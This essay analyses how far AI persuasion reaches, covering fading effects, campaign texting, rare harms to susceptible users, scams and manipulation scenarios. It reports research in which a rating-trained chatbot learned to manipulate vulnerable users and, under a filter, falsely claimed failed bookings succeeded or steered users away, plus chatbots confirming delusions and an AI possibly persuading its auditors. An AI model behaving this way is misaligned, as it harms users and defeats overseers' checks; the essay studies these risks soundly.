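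AI's effect did not fade faster than that of human persuaders. The human effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than humans at the follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect AI's effect to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of counter-arguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner.

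An effect that lasts for months is also unlikely to be just politeness towards the researchers. However, about a third of the participants did not return for the follow-up, which the researchers had not registered in advance. AI also succeeded at raising money for charity, but when people received a new bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

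Fading effects are a bigger problem for some persuaders than for others. A campaign can talk to people in the last few days before a vote, and someone who wants a payment or a signature may need the effect to last only a few minutes. A movement that wants a population's support for years has to keep persuading people.

### Repeating the message

A persuader can counter fading by returning to the same people, but how much this helps depends on whether the effects add up. Suppose a conversation moves someone 10 points and 40% of the effect remains a month later. If effects add up, monthly conversations would bring the total shift to 14 points after the second conversation and eventually to nearly 17. If each conversation only restores the original effect, the shift would stay between 4 and 10 points for as long as the conversations continued.

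In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found that one short partisan news item could still have an effect a week later. In one experiment, people chose which of nine technology companies the government should break up. A clip from MSNBC, a left-leaning American news channel, increased the number they chose by an average of 0.49, and a week later the effect was still 0.23. Other effects nearly disappeared within a week.

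In another experiment, by Baum and colleagues, some people read one article about legalising marijuana and others read two, a week apart. They found no reliable sign that two articles persuaded more than one, but their estimates were imprecise. Two articles from Fox News, a right-leaning channel, could have had anywhere from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. They calculated that even if a second article added as much as the first, detecting this would take about 33,000 people with their original design and 11,000 with a simpler one.

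It should be easier to test whether the effects of repeated AI conversations add up, because the number of people a study needs falls with the square of the effect size. The Fox article moved opinion by about 0.14 standard deviations, while the strongest AI conversations move it by about 0.5. With an effect that large, the simpler design would need only about 850 people if a second conversation added as much as the first, or about 3,400 if it added half as much.

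Kalla's study of a stealth chatbot comes closest to such a test, but the chatbot's arguments were unobtrusive and occasional, so its small effect is weak evidence about the effect of repeated, open persuasion.

Repetition can also irritate people. In *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, Skurka and Keating (2024) showed people campaign advertisements about distracted driving for nearly two weeks, varying how many they saw each day. Compared with control messages, the advertisements provoked more thought and more reactance, but did not increase fatigue or change attitudes. Most reactions stayed about the same over time, but anger rose with each exposure.

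Repeating a message may also move different audiences in opposite directions. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. People biased against scientific authority found the messages harder to understand and more exhausting, and became less likely to support action on climate change. Those biased in its favour responded in the opposite way. The researchers did not assign these biases at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain the result.

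A chatbot can make the same point in new words each time, or wait until someone asks about the subject. This may irritate people less, and it costs almost nothing, whereas a television campaign has to pay for each new advertisement.

### When the other side answers

In most political disputes, people hear from both sides. Baum and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that opposing arguments can undermine each other's effects. Figures from the study with debaters give a rough idea of how this might apply to AI. If opposing effects simply subtract, an AI that moves people by 13.9 points when nobody answers it would move them by 5.6 points when an elite debater does, and not at all when an equally persuasive AI does.

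Equally persuasive chatbots on opposite sides can leave average opinion unchanged while still changing individual people's views. If two rival chatbots each move a different tenth of the public by 14 points in opposite directions, the average stays the same, but a fifth of the public has changed its views. If both chatbots talk to the same tenth, those people may end up roughly where they started.

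Timing can also give one side an advantage in an otherwise equal contest. If one side's chatbot shifts voters by 14 points a month before an election and 40% of that effect lasts, the shift is 5.6 points on election day. An equally persuasive rival chatbot that talks to the same voters the night before would still have nearly its full 14-point effect.

Competition limits influence less if opponents don't know which claims to answer. They can watch a television advertisement and reply to it, but they normally can't see a voter's private conversation with a chatbot, which may make different claims to different voters.

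Unequal access to AI could weaken competition too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that campaigns, companies and governments with the best models could beat rivals who have a stronger case. But cheap AI could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with wealthier opponents.

Equal access wouldn't entirely remove the problem, because the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. If every campaign relied on the same few companies, and their models produced good arguments for one policy but refused requests to argue for another, those companies would influence the outcome. Campaigns can partly avoid this by running freely available models themselves, since extra training can make even a small model persuasive.

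### Learning to distrust the persuader

People might learn to dismiss AI persuasion as they encounter more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this possible but call the evidence for it weak. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the chatbot introduced itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and was equally persuasive either way.

Understanding how AI works may help more than knowing that a message comes from an AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a tutorial in which people act as a language model in training by predicting words, copying examples and choosing the answers that earn the highest reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 Americans to this tutorial or a video about the history of AI. An AI agent then asked participants for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them without giving a specific cause,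 or gave recommendations that favoured certain hotels.

The tutorial lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 40% of people would otherwise have been persuaded, about 28% would be after the tutorial. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the tutorial, and nobody knows whether the protection would last for months or work against a persuader that had learned to get around it.

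Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so distrust alone probably doesn't explain the difference. A more specific form of resistance would be useful, because people who distrusted AI in general would also reject its good advice.

Public anger can also lead institutions to act. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, revealed that University of Zurich researchers had secretly used AI to post more than 1,000 comments there over several months. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used AI to guess some users' age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

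Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers agreed not to publish their results. But the moderators learned about the experiment only because the researchers told them afterwards. A political campaign or foreign government running the same operation would have no reason to disclose it. The outcry is therefore better evidence that people object to covert AI persuasion than that they can detect it.

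### When people start the conversation

Getting people's attention is the largest cost in Chen and colleagues' estimates, and it falls sharply if people choose to talk to AI. During the 2026 US midterm elections, more campaigns used AI to text with voters. According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human usually writes the opening text, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. Convos, a company that provides this service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 in the first half of 2026.

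Even candidates who dislike AI may feel they need it. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who is "personally pretty against AI" but decided to use it to text voters. AI texting systems can hold thousands of conversations a day.

Most voters don't reply. Vector Political, another company in this business, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. It also estimated that 5 to 10% of people respond, and that 10 to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. If one person in 100 had a conversation and moved by 10 points, the average effect on everyone contacted would be 0.1 points.

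AI lets campaigns answer everyone who replies to their texts at little cost, but it doesn't make unwanted texts more welcome. One Ohio voter who received up to five political texts a day told NPR that the texts were very annoying and that it was impossible to know who was really behind them. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant.

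General-purpose chatbots have an advantage here, because voters come to them. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter, describes spending hours going through a ballot with ChatGPT. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. Only some of those searches concern politics.

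Several voters told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races that get little news coverage. Persuasion tends to work best when people have weak opinions, so a slanted answer could matter more in a local race than in a presidential one. ChatGPT offered to compare candidates by Johnson's own criteria but said it should not tell people how to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that in other conversations chatbots have recommended candidates and given voters wrong information about voting.

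A small bias in a popular assistant could have more effect than a very persuasive campaign chatbot. If a fifth of voters consulted an assistant and its bias moved them by 2 points, the average effect across all voters would be 0.4 points, four times that of the texting campaign in the example above. People also get much of this advice just before they vote, which leaves little time for the effect to fade. The 2 points are only an illustration, because no experiment has measured such a bias across an electorate.

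Chatbots may also strengthen opinions that people already have. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that supports someone's existing leaning, leaving them more confident but not necessarily better informed. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect AI to reinforce existing patterns of behaviour more than it transforms them. They also expect that most people will continue to consume little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve.

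### Which brakes technology can loosen

Some limits on influence come from people themselves. Most people have little time for politics, forget much of what they hear, and already know which party they prefer. A more capable model doesn't change these traits, though it can contact people often to counter forgetting and stay polite to avoid annoying them.

Other limits on influence come from costs that AI has already lowered. Holding a conversation, rewording an argument and repeating it a month later used to require a paid worker or a volunteer. AI can now do all three for a few cents. The lower cost matters most once someone is willing to listen. A campaign still has to pay for people's attention, but a company whose assistant they use every day already has it.

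Competition and public learning depend more on how a society is organised than on human nature or cost. They limit influence better when rivals have equally good AI, when outsiders can check what chatbots tell people in private, and when someone can expose covert persuasion. These conditions can improve or worsen within a few years.

These limits protect people most from an outsider seeking a lasting change in firm opinions, and least from an assistant they already consult, when the subject is one they have hardly thought about and they are about to make a decision.

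## When harm falls on a susceptible few

An average effect is a sensible measure for an election, because every vote counts the same and small shifts add up. But it is a poor measure of fraud, delusion or suicide, because a chatbot that leaves almost everyone unmoved can still do great harm if it badly affects one user in a thousand. The firm party loyalties and fading effects that keep public opinion stable do little to protect that user.

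### What a small trial misses

Suppose a chatbot severely harms one person in 1,000 and has no effect on anyone else. The chance that a group of n users contains no such person is 0.999ⁿ.

| People who use the chatbot | Chance that none of them is severely harmed |
| --- | --- |
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

An experiment with 1,000 participants usually gives the chatbot to only half of them. If the chatbot harms 1 in 1,000 users, such an experiment has a 61% chance of missing the harm. Even if 1,000 people use the chatbot and none are harmed, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 people among 100 million users.

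Even when an experiment includes people who are harmed, the average can hide the harm. If one participant in 1,000 changes their rating by 50 points on a 0 to 100 scale, the average moves by only 0.05 points. An experiment would need about 8 million participants for an 80% chance of detecting that, if ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Counting severe cases requires far fewer. If one person in 1,000 would have had a crisis anyway and the chatbot raises that to two, about 47,000 participants would be enough. Few persuasion experiments are that large, and most last only minutes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

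In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment about as large as the one in the example. They had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice, in conversations of five to ten exchanges. In some conversations, the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the person emotionally dependent or getting them to spend more. These conversations moved beliefs about 10 points in the intended direction, while those with no hidden aim moved them 1.4 points.

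About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot with a harmful aim. If one person in 1,000 were extremely susceptible, there would be a 71% chance that this group included no such person. The spread of results would not reveal such people either. Changes in belief had a standard deviation of 22.1 points both with and without a hidden aim, and it would rise only to about 22.3 if one person in 1,000 moved an extra 100 points.

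### A model that learned whom to manipulate

A chatbot can learn to treat susceptible people differently without anyone intending it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win good ratings from users. Other AI models played the users and scored each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as bad ones.

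In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they felt tempted to do something harmful, such as drinking, gambling or stealing. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice, but some, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", gave higher ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. In one conversation, a pharmacist considered selling her pharmacy's medication to pay for lottery tickets. The chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid getting caught.

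The model had learned to benefit from treating users differently, as a campaign does when it chooses its audience. Encouraging everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%, so it did best by telling gameable users apart from the rest. At first it could do this from user profiles, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

Williams and colleagues then ran tests without these obvious clues, in which half the users were gameable. In one test, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the model learned that users who liked red were gameable and those who liked blue were not. In another, both kinds of user started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Withholding personal data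 from a chatbot may therefore reduce this kind of targeting without preventing it.

The researchers tried two safeguards during training, and neither was reliable:

- They mixed in examples of safe behaviour. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.
- They had another AI model filter out harmful conversations. This often helped, but it backfired when the chatbot had to book flights or hotels with a tool that always failed. Without the filter, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With it, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, which is harder to detect.

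Standard tests did not catch the problem. On tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, the model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples improved scores on these tests but left the behaviour in the therapy setting mostly intact. A random check of 50 users would have a 36% chance of including no gameable users.

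The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce selective manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real products. Every user was simulated, and the researchers decided in advance that some would reward harmful replies. The results matter in practice only if some real people also reward such replies.

### What companies and hospitals have counted

Three sources give some idea of how many people might be at risk. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a crisis in a given week. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026)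 searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for patients whose psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, had worsened with chatbot use.

| What they counted | Share | Out of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | weekly ChatGPT users |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | weekly ChatGPT users |
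| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | weekly ChatGPT users |
| Chatbot confirmed a delusion or made up information | 0.076% | Claude conversations |
| User seemed to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | Claude conversations |
| Chatbot use worsened psychosis | 0.013% | mental health patients |

*From OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues, and Bergson and colleagues.*

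ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users around the time OpenAI made its estimates, according to Sharma and colleagues. With that many users, the estimates imply that about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning. Some people are in both groups.

OpenAI warns that conditions this rare are hard to measure. Suppose 300 users in every million show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detection system finds all of them but also wrongly flags 0.04% of everyone else, it will flag about 700 people, or 0.07% of users, most of them wrongly. Missed cases would lower the estimate instead.

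These are also counts of people in distress, not of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Someone planning suicide may have come to the chatbot for help. To learn whether ChatGPT makes such crises more common, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who don't use it.

Sharma and colleagues looked more directly at what the chatbot did. In the worst conversations, Claude confirmed people's beliefs that they were prophets, or that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. People usually brought the suspicion themselves, asked whether they were right, and built on each reassurance. Some then ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

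The same study offers some support for the assumption behind Williams and colleagues' experiment. Users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations that carried these risks, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were below average only when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or moral judgements in ways they seemed to regret. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings could therefore reward it for misleading people. But when Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training, its scores neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged the risky ones.

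The study covers single conversations, so it usually can't show what happened afterwards. The AI classifier was also imperfect, although more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

The Vanderbilt figure comes from 28 patients out of 215,712 who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Bergson and colleagues note that it is similar to OpenAI's estimates, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness in a single week, whatever the cause. The hospital study counted patients over more than three years, and only if a clinician had recorded that a chatbot was involved, which many clinicians may never have asked about.

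In Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous says that news reports led him to expect a wave of patients with AI psychosis, but it never came. Vanderbilt's clinicians began their study after seeing more patients with delusions related to AI, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Both experiences fit a rare problem. At the rate Vanderbilt found, a clinician with 1,000 patients would have about a one in eight chance of seeing any cases.

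### Influence, illness and heavy use

Someone who becomes deluded after weeks of heavy chatbot use may have been susceptible to the chatbot's influence. They may also already have been falling ill, or the illness may have led them to use the chatbot so much. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person.

Case reports provide the most detailed evidence that a chatbot can affect people with no known illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis and later discussed deeply personal matters with it. Within eight weeks, he believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT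 repeatedly supported these beliefs. He spent time in a psychiatric ward, and seven months after discharge he had no symptoms and a full-time job. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case in a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania.

These cases do not show that the chatbot caused the illness. Psychotic disorders often begin in early adulthood, when many people also use chatbots. Suppose one young adult in 5,000 has a first psychotic episode each year, and 10 million young adults use chatbots heavily. About 2,000 of those users would have a first episode that year even if chatbots were harmless, and some would leave long chat transcripts full of delusions.

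Psychosis that involves a chatbot can have other causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man whose episode it attributes to a substance, although a chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that reports of this kind cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. News coverage is even weaker evidence because the accounts come through journalists. In such coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or attempts to which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed.

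In the Vanderbilt records, illness usually seems to have come first. Reviewers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and triggered new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy. But 17 of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of psychosis patients who had used chatbots for ordinary tasks such as finding recipes. The two groups were similar in age, so youth doesn't explain the gap. Doctors may ask new patients more questions about what they have been doing, which could explain some of the difference. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

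A chatbot can harm someone who was already ill. If a person in the early stages of psychosis would have had only a mild episode but ends up in hospital because a chatbot confirmed their fears, the chatbot has harmed them. Their existing illness may be why they were susceptible.

Self-selection is easier to demonstrate. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, using a questionnaire that screens for early symptoms of psychosis. People who had used AI scored about the same as people who had never used it. But among users, 22% of those at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of those at low risk.

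Of the people who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. People already at risk may use chatbots more, which would make heavy users look less healthy than light users even if chatbots had no effect. Heavy use might also have raised some people's risk, and a single survey can't show which came first. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports a link between dependence on chatbots and mental health symptoms that is subject to the same uncertainty.

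Randomly assigning people to heavier or lighter chatbot use would remove the self-selection. But for outcomes as rare as psychosis, such a trial would need tens of thousands of participants, and researchers could not ethically push people at high risk into heavy use. Testing the chatbots themselves is easier. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a study in which three versions of ChatGPT often responded inappropriately to messages with psychotic content. Such tests don't measure how much worse these responses make someone who is ill.

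### Scams

Fraud is the clearest case where a persuader can succeed with an average effect close to zero. Suppose a scammer spends $500 to message a million people. One person in 1,000 replies, and one in 50 of those who reply pays $1,000. The scammer takes $20,000 from 20 victims, an average of 2 cents per person contacted.

A scammer doesn't need to know who is susceptible, because people select themselves by replying. An implausible story can even help, since sceptical people drop out before the scammer has put any time into them. Backfire hardly matters to a scammer, because people who delete a message in disgust do the scammer almost no harm unless they report it. A political campaign, by contrast, may lose the election if it annoys 99 voters for every one it wins.

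The main cost is talking to the people who reply. If a worker spends $25 worth of time on each of the 1,000 replies, the scam loses $5,500. If a chatbot handles each reply for 5 cents, the scam makes $19,450. Cheap conversation can therefore make a scam profitable even if AI is no more persuasive than the worker.

### When the same adaptation helps

A chatbot that can recognise vulnerable people can also treat them with more care. OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to train ChatGPT to notice signs of distress, avoid confirming delusions and direct people to professional help. In difficult conversations, clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians assessed the quality of the replies, not their effect on the people who received them.

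*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* cites evaluations suggesting that Woebot and Wysa, two chatbots built for mental health support, may ease depression and anxiety, but it describes this evidence as preliminary. The results may also not apply to general-purpose chatbots.

Shen and colleagues found that hidden harmful aims moved beliefs by about 10 points, while hidden helpful ones, such as encouraging rest or support from friends, had no clear effect. They suggest that people already agreed with much of the helpful advice, so their agreement had little room to rise. Agreement is also a poor measure of whether the advice helped, because someone who already believes in asking friends for support may still need encouragement to do it.

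Small trials miss rare benefits as easily as rare harms. If a chatbot talked one user in 1,000 out of suicide and drove another into psychosis, most experiments would detect neither. In Buck and Maheux's survey, people with more symptoms of psychosis risk were more likely to turn to AI for emotional support, so the same small group may be most affected by both good and bad replies.

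## What uneven influence does to each scenario of AI manipulation

Someone trying to swing an election needs to gain enough votes in total, but a fraudster needs only a few victims, and someone trying to corrupt a regulator may need only one official. Uneven responses can therefore defeat one kind of manipulator and help another. A rough calculation for each of the six scenarios shows which quantity matters most. Most of the inputs are invented, but they are in line with experimental results where those exist.

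### Swinging a close vote

A campaign's gain is the product of four numbers:

net votes = voters × share reached × effect × retention

Suppose a campaign's chatbot talks to 5% of 10 million voters and wins 3 extra votes per 100 conversations, and 40% of that gain lasts until election day. The campaign gains 6,000 votes. If they all come from its rival, the margin shifts by 12,000, because each switch adds a vote to one side and takes one from the other.

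| Change to the example | Net votes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6,000 |
| Chatbot reaches 1% of voters | 1,200 |
| Chatbot reaches 20% of voters | 24,000 |
| Effect of 1.5 points | 3,000 |
| Effect of 10 points | 20,000 |
| Retention of 14% | 2,100 |
| Nothing fades, because the conversations happen the night before | 15,000 |
| One person in five moves 3 points the wrong way | 3,600 |
| Equally persuasive rival talks to the same people | about 0 |

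An outside campaign would probably struggle most to get people into conversations. In the recruitment trial by Chen and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the people who saw an advertisement offering $1 then had a conversation. At that rate, advertising to all 10 million voters would produce about 88,000 conversations and roughly 1,100 votes, at about $220 per vote.

The row with backfire assumes the other four-fifths still move 3 points in the intended direction, so the average effect is 1.8 points. A published average already includes anyone who moved the wrong way, so subtracting backfire from it would count those people twice. A campaign that could identify and skip the backfiring fifth would gain 4,800 votes instead of 3,600. If it replaced them with voters who also move 3 points in the intended direction, it would gain 6,000.

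Unevenness therefore does little to protect a close election. The 6,000 votes count the same whether they come from a few very persuadable people or from slight movement among many, and a campaign that knows who is persuadable can do better than the average effect. Most elections are safer because their margins are larger and the other side campaigns too.

### Moving mass opinion far

Retention matters much more to a persuader who wants to change a whole society. Imagine a government that wants to raise support for one-party rule from 30% to 60% and keep it there. Each month it has to replace whatever support has faded:

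monthly persuasion needed = total shift × (1 − monthly retention)

If 40% of a shift survives each month, the government has to win back 18 points every month. In the study with debaters by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI achieved 13.9 points per conversation, so the government would fall short even if every citizen talked to the chatbot monthly and the effects added up fully. If a third of citizens never moved, the rest would have to move 27 points a month. If opponents cancelled three-quarters of the effect, the government would have to produce a shift of 72 points a month to keep 18. But if 90% of a shift survived each month, 3 points a month would be enough.

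Assuming that persuasion fades at a constant rate may understate the risk, because a small part of the effect seems to last. Nobody has shown that these lasting effects add up over repeated conversations. If they did, and if the 14% that remained in the study with debaters were permanent, a monthly conversation that moved someone 10 points would leave a lasting shift of 1.4 points each time, and a 30-point shift would take about 21 months. If only 3% remained, which is near the low end of the study's uncertainty range, the same shift would take more than eight years.

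Political identities normally change slowly. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, a period with two presidential elections. The essay also suggests that a persuader could get around the fading of its influence by persuading people to trust it more than other sources, so that they kept coming back before the effect wore off.

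Unevenness weakens this scenario, since people who aren't persuaded limit the total effect and can keep a rival view alive. But a government can remove the other obstacle, competition, by silencing its opponents. *Risks from AI persuasion* cites estimates that Chinese party workers write about 500 million social media posts, or 0.5% of the country's total, to improve the government's image, and notes that language models could easily automate this work.

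### Exploiting a susceptible few

For fraud, delusion or self-harm, the calculation leaves out most of the public:

people harmed = users × share who are susceptible × added risk for each

If a chatbot has 100 million users and raises the risk of serious harm by 5 percentage points for the one in 1,000 who are susceptible, it seriously harms 5,000 people. That number would be the same even if the other 99.9 million were impossible to persuade or moved the opposite way.

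Here unevenness makes the harm possible, because the same total influence spread evenly over all users would probably do no damage.

People who hold a harmful belief most firmly may be the hardest to help. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their analysis of transcripts from a 2024 experiment in which the chatbot DebunkBot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The original researchers found that beliefs changed, but in the transcripts, resistance was central to the conversations with people most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it that it saw everything as sunshine and rainbows when the world was much darker.

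Wardle and colleagues argue that overall results can hide such differences, and they warn that a debunking chatbot might strengthen the beliefs of people who resist it. They raise this as a possible harm to study and don't claim to have measured it. Even if a correction doesn't backfire, it may not be as persuasive as the chatbot that first reassured the deluded person, so a second conversation can't be relied on to undo the first.

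### Swaying a handful of powerful people

Average effects are a poor guide to whether an AI could persuade one particular minister or executive, who may be far more or less persuadable than the public. The nearest evidence is Coppock's experiment with a newspaper article about a flat tax, in which policy professionals changed their views about half as much as an online sample did. But that was a single article written for a general audience, whereas someone who wanted to influence a minister could study that minister for months and try repeatedly. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that we should expect a capable AI to be at least as persuasive as the most charismatic people are when they have plenty of time and information about their target.

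Repeated attempts carry a risk that mass campaigns mostly avoid, because a clumsy one may alert the target. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the same chance of alerting the target for good, then a manipulator who keeps trying has this overall chance:

chance of eventual success = chance of success per attempt ÷ (chance of success + chance of alerting the target)

If each attempt at manipulation has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of alerting the target, a manipulator who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds one time in three. If the chance of alerting the target is only 1%, the manipulator succeeds 83% of the time. Halving the chance of detection helps the manipulator as much as doubling the chance of success, so an official's ability to notice manipulation may matter as much as their ability to resist an argument.

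Differences between people limit what persistence can achieve. If each of twenty undetected attempts has a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 64% of the time. But the 5% might be an average of two types of official, half who have a 10% chance of giving in each time and half who never give in. Twenty attempts on a randomly chosen official would then succeed only 44% of the time, and no number of attempts could raise that above 50%. An official who has already refused ten times is probably one who never gives in.

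The same differences help a manipulator who can choose the target. If one official in 20 has a 30% chance of giving in and the other 19 have a 1% chance, a single attempt on a random official has about a 2.5% chance of success, compared with 30% for a manipulator who knows which official to approach.

Institutions can protect themselves by requiring several people to agree. If each person independently has a 5% chance of being persuaded, a manipulator who needs any one of 20 officials has a 64% chance of success. The chance falls to one in 400 if two particular officials must agree, and to about one in 30,000 if a majority of a nine-member committee must. These figures hold only if people reach their views separately. If all nine members rely on the same assistant and one argument either convinces them all or convinces nobody, the chance rises to 5%. This matters for the possibility, raised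 by Hackenburg and colleagues, that a misaligned AI could persuade the people who audit it.

### Dividing or demobilising a public

A persuader who wants division cares about the direction in which each group moves:

change in the gap = effect on group A − effect on group B

A persuader trying to divide two parties wants them to react in opposite ways, which would ruin an ordinary campaign. If a message moves one party up 5 points and the other down 5, the gap between them widens by 10 points, but a test that measured only the average effect would show zero.

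Facts rarely produce opposite reactions, so someone who wants to set groups against each other would probably do better with endorsements from polarising figures, though even these don't always split people by party. The rarity of backfire, which reassures people who want to correct falsehoods, also makes it harder to divide groups.

A persuader can also widen the gap between two parties without any backfire, by sending each party arguments for the side of a policy debate it already favors. If each party moves 5 points further in that direction, the gap widens by 10 points. This can happen even if both parties would move in parallel when shown the same information. But if the messages reach only 5% of the public and 40% of the effect lasts, the overall gap widens by only 0.2 points.

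Keeping people at home requires even less agreement. If a persuader contacts 250,000 likely supporters of one candidate and lowers their turnout by 2 percentage points, the candidate loses 5,000 votes. Each lost vote changes the margin by one, whereas a voter who switches sides changes it by two. If a fifth of the contacts go to the rival's supporters by mistake, the net loss falls to 3,000. If all the contacts are correct but the message annoys a quarter of the recipients and makes them 2 points more likely to vote, the loss falls to 2,500. Demobilisation therefore benefits from differences between the two sides' supporters, but backfire within the target group still reduces its effect.

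An official who notices manipulation can stop listening, but a public that learns of a covert campaign may become more suspicious of everyone, including honest sources. Discovery could therefore partly achieve the persuader's aim if that aim is to spread distrust.

### Slow influence through everyday assistants

An assistant that leans one way already reaches many people, and it can influence them again before the earlier effect has faded. Its total effect depends mainly on how much of each small shift lasts. If regular use moves someone 0.1 points a week and 98% of the accumulated shift survives each week, the total eventually levels off at 5 points, compared with 0.5 points if only 80% survives.

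Short experiments can hardly distinguish these cases. After eight weeks, the shift would be about 0.7 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second, a difference too small for a study of a few thousand people to detect reliably. Kalla's eight-week test of a stealth chatbot, which found a 1-point shift on a yes-or-no question, is good evidence against rapid covert conversion but much weaker evidence about the effects of several years of use.

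Researchers also don't know how strongly popular assistants favor one side on most subjects, whether the influences of different assistants cancel out for people who use several, or how much an assistant affects people by choosing which facts they see. Comparing users with non-users wouldn't isolate an assistant's effect, because the two groups differ in other ways. A company could randomly vary its assistant's answers for a year and survey users about their opinions, but it would be deliberately slanting the advice some of them relied on.

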